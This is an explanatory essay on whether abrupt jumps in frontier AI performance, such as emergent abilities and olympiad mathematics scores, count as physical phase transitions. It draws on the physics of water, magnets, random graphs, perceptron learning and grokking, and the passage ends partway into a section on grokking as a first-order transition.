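# Whether sharp jumps in frontier AI performance are phase transitions in generalisation

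## Frontier models, hard tasks and the jumps in dispute

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective state of a system at a critical value of some condition. For example, water at ordinary pressure stays liquid until it cools to 0 °C, then freezes. A new frontier AI model (one that, at its release, scores above every earlier model on the measure in question) occasionally does far better than its predecessor on tasks that the predecessor mostly failed. Some researchers and commentators call these jumps phase transitions, suggesting that the model's generalisation (its success on tasks that were not in the training data, including tasks of an altered kind) has changed state much as water does.

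A sharp jump is a rise in score between successive models that is much larger than the earlier rises, whatever the cause. Calling it a phase transition is a fairly demanding claim about the cause.

### How developers train and test a model

Most of the models in dispute are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For language models, it is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, its loss on the token is about 1.39, and if it gave a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

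Model size is the number of parameters, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates loss to size, data or compute. A typical one is L(C) = L∞ + aC⁻ᵇ, where C is compute, L∞ is the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces the loss above L∞ by the same fraction.

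Loss reveals little about whether a model can do arithmetic or write a proof, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model generation is the group of models that a developer releases at one stage, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 series and then its GPT-6 series. Generations differ in much besides size. The developer may have changed the data, the training method, the time the model spends on a question and the software around it, and outsiders often cannot tell which change improved the results.

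### The claim of 2022

The comparison with physics took hold with models that are now several generations old. On most tasks in BIG-bench, a language-model benchmark of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, scores rose smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The BIG-bench researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour, and others likened it to water freezing.

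In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such cases from BIG-bench and elsewhere, and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the curve of the smaller models. They contrasted this with the scaling laws for loss, which hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. Plotted against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They also called this kind of change a "phase transition", meaning "a dramatic change in overall behavior" that nobody would have foreseen by studying smaller systems.

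Later writers repeat Wei and colleagues' arithmetic example, in which models added and subtracted three-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA did the same at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). The two thresholds differ by a factor of five in compute, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues also noted that better training data might produce an ability at a smaller scale. A shifting threshold is not by itself evidence against a phase transition, since the boiling point of water also changes with pressure.

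Researchers had reason to be surprised by results on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same broad design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute.

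Wei and colleagues also recognised a weakness in their own evidence, because a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the score had not yet moved. They thought this was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice tasks. Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues later made the same objection much more forcefully.

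The models discussed so far are no longer current, but the phase-transition vocabulary is still in use. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025) still traced interest in phase-transition analogies to the gains from GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family, plotting performance against compute. Recent claims are based on comparisons of successive releases, with performance plotted against release date, which is not a physical condition that anyone can adjust.

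### The record in olympiad mathematics

The best-known recent rise in performance is on school mathematics olympiads. The problems are new each year, which limits the chance that a model has seen them in training, and contestants must write full proofs. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each have six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42.

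In March 2025, reasoning models scored poorly on the USAMO. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models four attempts at each of that month's problems and had experts with national-team experience mark the proofs. Among the models already public when the problems came out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an average of 10.3 points, and none of the others got past 2.0. The best of the newer models added over the following months, a DeepSeek model from late May, reached 12.6. The leading models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

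In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that their models had scored 35 points on that year's IMO, solving five of the six problems. The IMO certified Google's result; OpenAI did not enter the contest and tested its model on the problems separately, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Compared with the spring scores, this looks like a jump from a quarter of the marks to five sixths in four months.

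*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives good reasons to discount the IMO result. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one rated 50. Google had already announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The contest therefore had no problem in the range that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI saw the real gain in reliability, because the systems had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

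At the next USAMO, in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 points out of 42, as the newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded at the time. At the July IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0 scored a full 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The model is the lightest of a family of three from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu). Huawei also announced a 42, but 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, pointed out that it used a system optimised for the contest, not a general model. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reported that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the same questions to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four scored 42.

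The best scores rose from about 10 points to 42 in sixteen months, which is very fast by any ordinary standard. It is harder to say whether the rise included a sharp jump, because the record covers only a few dates and two contests, with problems of uneven difficulty and a mixture of public models, experimental models and purpose-built systems. The six systems with full marks may also differ considerably in ability, but the contest can no longer measure the difference.

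Research mathematics leaves models more room to improve. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a testing platform that has retired its olympiad benchmarks and now draws questions from recent research papers. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score an estimated 17.6% on the current questions; GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%. Between those two models, the lead changed several times among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The paper singles out the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra as a "big jump". That step was at most about 26 points, because GPT-5.6 ranks above a model that scores 54.3% and no model has beaten 80.6%. It was a big improvement by a model series that already scored above half, unlike the 2022 pattern of near-zero scores followed by a sudden rise.

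### Inflection points in practical use

Some recent claims are not based on scores. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes three moments between November 2025 and October 2026 when LLMs changed what he could do in a day's work.

The first of Willison's moments came with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. Coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision, began to give him the right result by default. Before that, he had to correct them so often that they didn't clearly speed up his work. The second came in June and July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 introduced what he calls "Fable class models", which can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and provides the tools. The third, in September and October, was a marked improvement in 3D modelling and game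 design. Willison is undecided whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, marks a fourth moment or is another incremental improvement.

Willison's claim is about practical reliability, and it comes from one experienced user. An assistant becomes worth using once its mistakes waste less time than its work saves. If the error rate falls steadily, the assistant will still reach that point at some particular release, and the user will notice an abrupt change in daily work. Willison's experience is good evidence that something useful changed for him, but it is not evidence for or against a break in the underlying curve.

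### Three claims that share a phrase

"Phase transition" can therefore mean at least three different things when applied to a model. The weakest claim is that the model's score rose surprisingly fast. Supporting this requires scores on the same measure from enough earlier models to show what rise to expect, and some idea of how much scores vary by chance.

A stronger claim is that the model has acquired a method that its predecessors did not have. A higher mark cannot establish this, because a model can also earn one by making fewer mistakes with an old method, which is how Epoch AI interpreted the 2025 gold medals. A change in visible behaviour does not settle the question either. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues found that models almost always claimed to have solved the olympiad problems, however bad the proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements, none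 of its 168 responses claimed a proof; 77 identified the statement as false and 91 admitted failure. Training that rewards candour could produce this difference without giving the model a new way of doing mathematics. Better evidence comes from inside the network. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes small models that abruptly improve at using earlier text during training, just as components that find and continue repeated patterns form.

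The physicist's claim is that the system crossed a critical point. Supporting it requires an experiment that varies one condition in small steps and shows that the change is concentrated at one value and becomes sharper as the system gets larger. A list of released models doesn't provide that evidence.

Writers easily conflate different claims about these jumps. *Emergence* (2025) begins with the public's surprise at ChatGPT, compares it with a phase transition, and then credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison rigorous. But their definition requires only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones, so a skill that grew gradually over a hundredfold range of sizes would meet it.

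The discussion below starts with the physicist's definition of a phase transition and the learning systems in which researchers have shown that it holds. It then covers the ordinary explanations of a jump: the scoring rule, the benchmark and the test conditions. Next, it considers whether the gain carries over to new and altered tasks, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, and whether a faster trend would account for it. The last tests are experiments that vary size, data and random seed one at a time. The discussion then applies the tests to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a worked example.

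## What would make a jump a phase transition

A phase is a range of conditions over which a system behaves in qualitatively the same way. Water at 20 °C and water at 60 °C are both liquid, so they are in the same phase. The control parameter is the condition, such as temperature or pressure, that an experimenter varies to move the system between phases. The order parameter is a quantity whose behaviour distinguishes the phases. For boiling water it is usually the density, and for a magnet it is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic moments align.

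### Water and magnets

When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density falls about 1,600-fold, and no part of it settles at a density in between. Physicists call such a jump in the order parameter, here the density, a first-order, or discontinuous, transition. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) begins its account with Thomas Andrews's experiments on carbon dioxide in 1869. Andrews found that the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at a critical point (31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres for carbon dioxide).

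A magnet has a different kind of transition, called continuous (or second-order). Iron has no magnetisation of its own above about 770 °C, and as it cools through that temperature, its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump. Below this critical temperature, iron can also go through a first-order transition, in which its magnetisation flips when an experimenter reverses the magnetic field around it. The flip gets smaller as the magnet warms and vanishes at the critical temperature (Kadanoff, 2009, *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*).

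A continuous transition can still be very steep. The Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet, is a grid of arrows that each point up or down, where neighbouring arrows have less energy if they point the same way. On a flat square grid, the exact solution gives a magnetisation of zero at the critical temperature and 69% of the maximum at a temperature only 1% lower. Readings taken at a few widely spaced temperatures would make this continuous change look like a jump.

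### Why a steep curve is not enough

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. In equilibrium, the probability of each arrangement of a system's parts is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the arrangement's energy and T is the temperature in energy units. The system's bulk properties follow from the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all arrangements. A finite Ising model has finitely many arrangements, and each term is positive and changes smoothly with temperature, so the sum and its logarithm are also smooth. A true break in the curve of a bulk property against temperature requires an infinite sum, and hence an infinite system.

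Physicists took some time to accept this. According to Kadanoff, those at a 1937 meeting could not agree on whether the sum could explain a sharp transition, so the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, called a vote. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) acknowledges that the general argument is not a rigorous theorem, and some physicists are still trying to define transitions for finite systems. In practice, everyday matter has so many particles (perhaps 10²⁰ in a cubic centimetre of air, by Kadanoff's estimate) that nobody can see the rounding.

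The mathematics also explains why larger systems change more abruptly. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give the general form in a primer for machine-learning researchers. The probability that the order parameter has the value m is

p(m) ∝ exp[−Λ s(m)],

where s(m) is a smooth function and Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. The system is most likely to be near the lowest point of s. In a continuous transition, the lowest point moves gradually away from m = 0. In a first-order transition, s has two low points, and the deeper one changes places with the shallower one as the control parameter passes its critical value.

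If the two low points have the same width and differ in depth by Δ, the odds of finding the system in the deeper one are exp(ΛΔ) to 1. When Λ is 100, the chance of finding the system in the second low point rises from 10% to 90% as that point goes from 0.022 shallower than the first to 0.022 deeper. Increasing Λ alone to 10,000 makes that range a hundred times narrower, even though the function s is just as smooth.

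A steep curve from a system of one size could therefore be a phase transition smoothed by the system's finite size, or a crossover, which Lavie and colleagues define as a rapid but smooth change that never becomes a true break, however large the system gets. The choice of axis can also make steady growth look sudden. If a model's score is proportional to training compute, at 1% for 10²² FLOPs, 10% for 10²³ and 100% for 10²⁴, the usual logarithmic compute axis shows a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

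### A worked example: the random graph

A random graph is one of the simplest systems with a phase transition. It is a network of n nodes in which each pair is linked with probability p, so each node has c = p(n − 1) links on average. A component is a set of nodes connected to each other by paths along the links. When c is small, the graph consists of many small components, but when c is large, one giant component contains a sizeable fraction of all the nodes. Here c is the control parameter, n is the size of the system, and the order parameter is S, the fraction of nodes in the giant component.

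*The structure and function of complex networks* gives a short derivation of S for very large graphs. Let u be the probability that a node is outside the giant component. A node with k links is outside only if all k of its neighbours are, which has probability uᵏ. In a large random graph, the probability that a node has k links is cᵏe⁻ᶜ/k!. Averaging uᵏ over all values of k gives u = exp[c(u − 1)]. Since S = 1 − u, this becomes

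S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 is always a solution. When S is small, the right-hand side is about cS. If c is below 1, the right-hand side stays below S for every positive S, so there is no other solution and no giant component. If c is above 1, the right-hand side starts out larger than S and then levels off, so the two sides are equal again at some positive value, which is the size of the giant component. Intuitively, the threshold is at c = 1 because a search of the graph from one node finds about c further links to follow at each new node. The search soon dies out if c is below 1 and can keep growing if c is above 1.

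| Average links per node, c | Fraction of nodes in the giant component, S | Average component size for a random node outside the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 10.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

The transition is continuous, because S grows from zero. Just above c = 1, S is about 2(c − 1), so the slope of the curve changes from 0 to 2 at c = 1. The last column gives 1/(1 − c + cS), which goes to infinity as c approaches 1 from either side.

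A graph with a finite number of nodes has no such corner. *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window* (Nachmias and Peres, 2007) describes a blurred region around c = 1 that is about n^(−1/3) wide, which is about 0.1 for a thousand nodes and about 0.01 for a million. Inside this region, the largest component has roughly n^(2/3) nodes, but its exact size varies by chance from one graph to the next, while outside the region its size is close to a predictable value. *Critical Percolation on Random Networks with Prescribed Degrees* (2018) describes how, as c increases, the components are at first mostly trees (they have no loops), then they merge, and then the giant component appears.

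In a thousand-node graph, the largest component would grow quickly between about c = 0.9 and c = 1.1, and a researcher with only that graph could not tell whether this was a rounded phase transition or a crossover. Repeating the measurement with a million nodes would make them much easier to tell apart, because the range of rapid growth would be ten times narrower for a phase transition but about as wide as before for a crossover.

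### Signatures of a transition

The most direct evidence of a phase transition is that the change gets sharper as the system gets larger. A stricter test is whether it sharpens according to a rule. Near a critical point, physicists expect the order parameter m to follow the form

m ≈ N^(−β/ν) F[(g − g_c) N^(1/ν)],

where N is the size of the system, g is the control parameter, g_c is its critical value, β and ν are constants, and F is one function that is the same for every size. If this form holds, the experimenter can rescale both axes and the curves from all the different sizes will fall on top of one another. This is called data collapse, and the general method is finite-size scaling. For the random graph, β is 1 and ν is 3, so the rule is to multiply both c − 1 and the largest component's share of the nodes by n^(1/3). A thousand-node graph at c = 1.1 then corresponds to a million-node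 graph at c = 1.01, where the largest component's share is on average about a tenth as big.

Dolfi, Gukelberger and colleagues (2014), in *A model project for reproducible papers*, carried out the whole procedure for the flat Ising magnet, on grids from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256. They first found the temperature at which the magnetisation, m, fluctuated most, about 2.275 in the model's units. They then plotted the average of m² divided by the square of the average of |m| against temperature for each grid size. The curves for successive sizes crossed near the critical temperature. By extrapolating the crossing points to infinite size, they got a critical temperature of 2.26934, against an exact value of 2.269185. The gap is about two and a half times their stated margin of error, but less than one part in ten thousand. Finally, they rescaled the temperature axis, and the curves collapsed onto one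 another near the critical point.

Collapse is less convincing when researchers can adjust the constants. *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections* warns that researchers can sometimes force data "into collapse" with the wrong values, and that it is hard to know whether the systems are large enough for the rule to apply. The Ising case is persuasive because theorists already knew both ν and the critical temperature.

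Another sign of a continuous transition is that the order parameter fluctuates widely near the critical point, because the function s is almost flat around its minimum. In a fluid, patches of higher and lower density become large enough to scatter light, which turns the clear fluid milky. In the random graph, the average size of the smaller components rises steeply as c approaches 1 from either side. Kadanoff describes the same behaviour in a finite magnet, whose response to a small magnetic field peaks near the critical temperature, with a taller peak when the magnet has more particles.

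First-order transitions often give less warning. Lavie and colleagues point out that the old state can remain stable up to the transition and beyond it, because the original low point can persist after a second one becomes deeper. This produces two signatures, coexistence and hysteresis. Coexistence means that both states are present at once, as liquid and vapour are at the boiling point. Hysteresis means that the point at which the system switches depends on the direction of change. Very pure water can stay liquid many degrees below 0 °C as it cools, but ice melts at 0 °C as it warms.

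Both signatures become clearer in larger systems. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) compares small Ising magnets just below the critical temperature, with no outside field, where "mostly up" and "mostly down" are equally likely states. The distribution of the magnetisation has two peaks, one for each state. A 16 × 16 grid flips between them less often than an 8 × 8 grid and spends less time with its magnetisation near zero. To flip, the grid has to pass through arrangements that are half up and half down, and the energy of those arrangements increases with the size of the grid, so a very large magnet stays in whichever state it started in.

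### Control parameter, order parameter and size in learning

In a learning system, the amount of training data is a natural control parameter, because an experimenter can set it precisely and change it in small steps while keeping everything else the same. The amount of noise in the data would also work, as would the difficulty of the task if the model stays the same. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) varies difficulty by increasing the size of the state that a task involves. It puts the critical size at about 14 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 9.8 and 18.9 for three older models. However, it locates each critical point by finding where performance crosses a fixed threshold. Any smooth curve that passes through the threshold has such a point, so these estimates are useful for comparing models but are not evidence of a phase transition.

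The order parameter should describe what the network as a whole is doing. Lavie and colleagues study a small network that has to learn to copy the previous token. It has one attention layer, the component that lets a language model draw on other tokens in its input. Their order parameter measures how strongly the attention pattern matches copying rather than spreading evenly over the whole input. A test score is a poorer choice because a network can get the same score in different ways. However, success on tasks outside the training data could be used if the score gives credit for partial progress.

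Size is the hardest of the three to choose. *Emergence* lists run time, the amount of training data and the number of parameters as possible meanings of "size" for a language model. The experimenter cannot use the same quantity as both the size and the control parameter. This is a problem for the 2022 evidence from Wei and colleagues, who plotted scores against training compute. Compute increases with model size, so their horizontal axis already included the most natural measure of size. That left no separate measure of size to increase while checking whether the curve sharpened.

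The random graph avoids this problem because its control parameter is the number of links per node. The total number of links would have a different critical value for every n. A learning experiment could similarly use the number of training examples per parameter, or whatever ratio keeps the critical value steady as the network grows. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) writes out the finite-size scaling form for language models, with parameter count as N, but only as a hypothesis. Its models range from 1.5 billion to about 30 billion parameters and come from several families, so they differ in much more than size. A proper test would need models of one design at several sizes.

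With those choices made, an experimenter could look for each signature, though each also has an ordinary explanation to rule out.

| Signature | What to look for in a learning experiment | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening with size | The ability appears over a narrower range of data per parameter in larger networks | The larger networks also had better data or longer training |
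| Data collapse | One rescaling rule brings together the curves from all sizes | With only two or three sizes, many rules fit |
| Peak in fluctuations | Networks that differ only in random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance elements) differ most near the critical point | Pass-or-fail scores always scatter most when the pass rate is near 50% |
| Two coexisting states | At the same settings, some seeds produce the ability and others do not, with few in between | Some runs got stuck or stopped too early |
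| Hysteresis | A network that has the ability keeps it when training continues with less data than a new network needs to acquire it | Training was too short for the network to lose the ability |

The random-seed tests need many training runs, which is practical for small networks and very expensive for frontier models.

Release date cannot be a control parameter, because nothing in the network depends on it. If a developer waits six months to release a finished model, the jump on the chart moves by six months, but the model stays the same. The models on the chart also differ in data, design and training method, and nobody can move one back past a critical date to see whether the ability disappears. A chart of scores against release dates can show that progress has become faster, but it can't show how one system responds to a changing condition, because it tracks developers' output over time.

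The number of training steps is a less clear case. Experimenters can choose it, and they often plot performance against it, as in studies of grokking, where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. But the definitions above concern the state a system settles into, and a training curve follows a network that has not settled yet. Similarly, a record of ice forming on a pond overnight follows the freezing at one temperature. Lavie and colleagues note that even exact formulas for how long each stage of training takes cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. They therefore analyse which attention pattern is most probable for a given amount of data, whether or not a particular training run reaches it.

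### The objection that scale is many things

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, doubt that the comparison with physics suits language models. They argue that the control parameter in physics is typically a single quantity, such as temperature, whereas "scale" in plots of language-model abilities stands for a huge body of human writing, a network's many interdependent parameters, or both. They add that it is unclear whether language-model abilities have distinct phases.

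Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple and nearly identical parts, such as molecules, produce complex behaviour together. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in their structure from a complex environment. A sudden improvement in a knowledge-in system may only mean that training has supplied the last missing piece. They compare this to a program that works only once its final control loop is in place. The improvement is real and abrupt, but they would not call it emergent.

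The best reply is that physical systems also depend on many conditions, and physicists deal with this by changing one at a time. The state of water depends on its temperature, its pressure and anything dissolved in it, so physicists draw phase diagrams, which show the phase under each combination of conditions. Lavie and colleagues do the same for their small network. They vary the number of training sequences at a fixed sequence length and vocabulary size, then repeat this for other lengths and vocabulary sizes to map how the critical amount of data shifts.

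Temperature summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules. It works as a single control parameter because two samples of water at the same temperature and pressure behave alike, whatever their individual molecules are doing. Researchers can test whether the amount of training data works the same way by drawing several datasets of equal size from the same source, training a network on each, and seeing whether the ability appears at about the same amount of data every time. If it does, the complexity of the text doesn't prevent its quantity from serving as a single control parameter.

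This answers the objection for controlled experiments, but not for comparisons between released models, which differ in several ways at once. As *Emergence* explains, water can go from liquid to gas around the critical point, through high pressure and high temperature, with every property changing smoothly. It can also go between the same two states by boiling, with a sudden drop in density. Someone who knew only the starting point and the end point couldn't tell which route the water had taken. Similarly, comparing two successive frontier models can't tell us whether there was a phase transition between them, however large the difference in their scores.

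One of the critics' demands also still applies after this reply. Krakauer and colleagues hold that a model's outward behaviour cannot establish that it has entered a new phase, and that researchers have to find a reorganisation inside the network. They accept that this can happen, and their most persuasive example is a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images. As such networks get larger, their error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and fall again. Krakauer and colleagues don't count this pattern alone as evidence, since simple linear regression can produce it too. But they cite work by Guth and Ménard in which the peak coincided with a qualitative change in the statistical structure of the network's weights, and they regard that as evidence of a phase transition.

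## Where phase transitions in learning have been shown

The best-understood phase transition in a learning system occurs in a single artificial neuron that learns a rule from examples. Around 1990, physicists worked out how this system behaves, including the amount of data at which the transition occurs. Training runs of larger networks are harder to analyse, and most studies of them establish only some of the signatures of a transition.

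### A neuron that learns its rule all at once

A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In the binary perceptron, each weight is also +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels a set of random inputs, and a "student" has to find weights that give the same labels. In the theory, the student's weights are chosen at random from all the settings that get every training example right.

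The control parameter is α, the number of training examples per weight, and N is the size of the system. The order parameter is the overlap R = 1 − 2d, where d is the fraction of weights on which student and teacher differ. R is 1 when the student has found the rule and 0 when half its weights are wrong, as expected from a random guess.

In *First-order transition to perfect generalization in a neural network with binary synapses* (1990), Géza Györgyi calculated how the error rate of a network with a very large number of binary weights changes as it learns from more examples. The error rate on new inputs falls gradually to roughly 25%, then drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby covered the same transition in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992).

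The drop comes from a competition between error and entropy, which here is the logarithm of the number of possible students. About exp[N h(d)] students have a fraction d of their weights wrong, where h(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). Each of them disagrees with the teacher on a random input with probability ε = arccos(1 − 2d)/π, so its chance of getting all αN training examples right is (1 − ε)^(αN). The average number of these students that survive the training data is therefore about

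exp{N[h(d) + α ln(1 − ε)]}.

There are far more students with many wrong weights than with few, but each is also more likely to fail an example. The average number of students that pass every example shrinks towards zero once α exceeds h(d)/[−ln(1 − ε)], shown in the last column below.

| Weights wrong, d | Error rate on new inputs, ε | Entropy per weight, h | Examples per weight that eliminate these students |
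|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 15% | 25% | 0.42 | 1.45 |
| 30% | 37% | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Students very close to the teacher are rare, and they still make a fair number of mistakes, so a modest amount of data eliminates them. The last students to be eliminated have about 15% of their weights wrong and an error rate of about 25%. By then no students remain between them and the teacher, so the error rate drops straight from about 25% to zero. If the weights could take any value, there would always be students slightly closer to the teacher, and the error rate would decline smoothly.

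This simple count gives a threshold of 1.45, higher than Györgyi's 1.245 for a typical training set, because a few unusual training sets leave enormous numbers of wrong students and inflate the average.

The factor N in the exponent has the same effect as Λ in the general formula for phase transitions, so the change sharpens as the system grows. At 1.6 examples per weight, the formula gives an average of about 0.01 surviving students with 15% of their weights wrong when N is 100, and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ when N is 1,000.

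These results concern which weights fit the data. A training algorithm that changes a few weights at a time could take an extremely long time to find the teacher's weights, even when no other weights fit the data.

### Grokking, step by step

The best-known abrupt change in a training run is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Grokking*, using a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, with about 400,000 parameters. One of the tasks was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The researchers trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the examples how the numbers relate.

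The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the half of the examples held out from training stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. For this run, the researchers switched off weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, to show how late generalisation can begin.

The delay is remarkable, but the late rise looks steep partly because charts of this result usually have a logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, the climb from chance to near-perfect accuracy would take up about nine-tenths of the run.

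Power and colleagues also varied the amount of data, which is a proper control parameter. They trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using different fractions of the full table of combinations. When the training data covered around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by between five and eight. Networks trained for a fixed time therefore fail to generalise below some amount of data, but longer training would lower that threshold. The experiment shows that generalisation time depends strongly on the amount of data, but it doesn't locate a critical point.

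### What happened inside the network before the rise

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer solves a similar task, addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised the training sums quickly and generalised to the others after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

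The finished network adds by rotation. It represents a number a as the angle 2πka/113, for several whole numbers k, and uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b. It scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113] over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five cosines equal 1 for the right answer. With k = 14 alone, an answer wrong by 8 would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. With all five weighted equally, it would score about 1.4, while the right answer would score 5.

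Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

They then used the five frequencies to build two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. Applied to saved copies of the network from throughout training, the measures divide the run into three stages:

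| Epochs | Ordinary training and test loss | Progress measures | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | The network memorises its examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | The rotation method forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | Weight decay removes the memorised answers |

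The network had therefore built the general method well before its test results improved. Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking comes from the gradual strengthening of a mechanism, followed by the removal of the components that memorise the training data, rather than from a sudden shift.

The test loss, a continuous score, also fell suddenly, so pass-or-fail scoring alone does not explain the abruptness. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar pattern in networks that learn parity (whether a count is odd or even). Both error and loss drop abruptly, while the relevant weights grow more gradually. Finding smooth change in an internal measure evidently does not rule out abrupt change in a continuous score, or vice versa.

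Researchers could build the progress measures only after training, when they knew which five frequencies the network had ended up using. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general notion of criticality that would predict when the change will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem across the field, where nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective.

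The delay also depends heavily on the training set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-style tasks where researchers first saw it. They traced grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. In the modular-addition experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). With enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, although both losses still fell sharply at some point during training.

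### Grokking as a first-order transition

None of these results shows that grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because they mainly describe changes over training time. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) instead analyses the state a network settles into after very long, noisy training. This removes time from the problem and allows a comparison with the theory of phase transitions in water and magnets.

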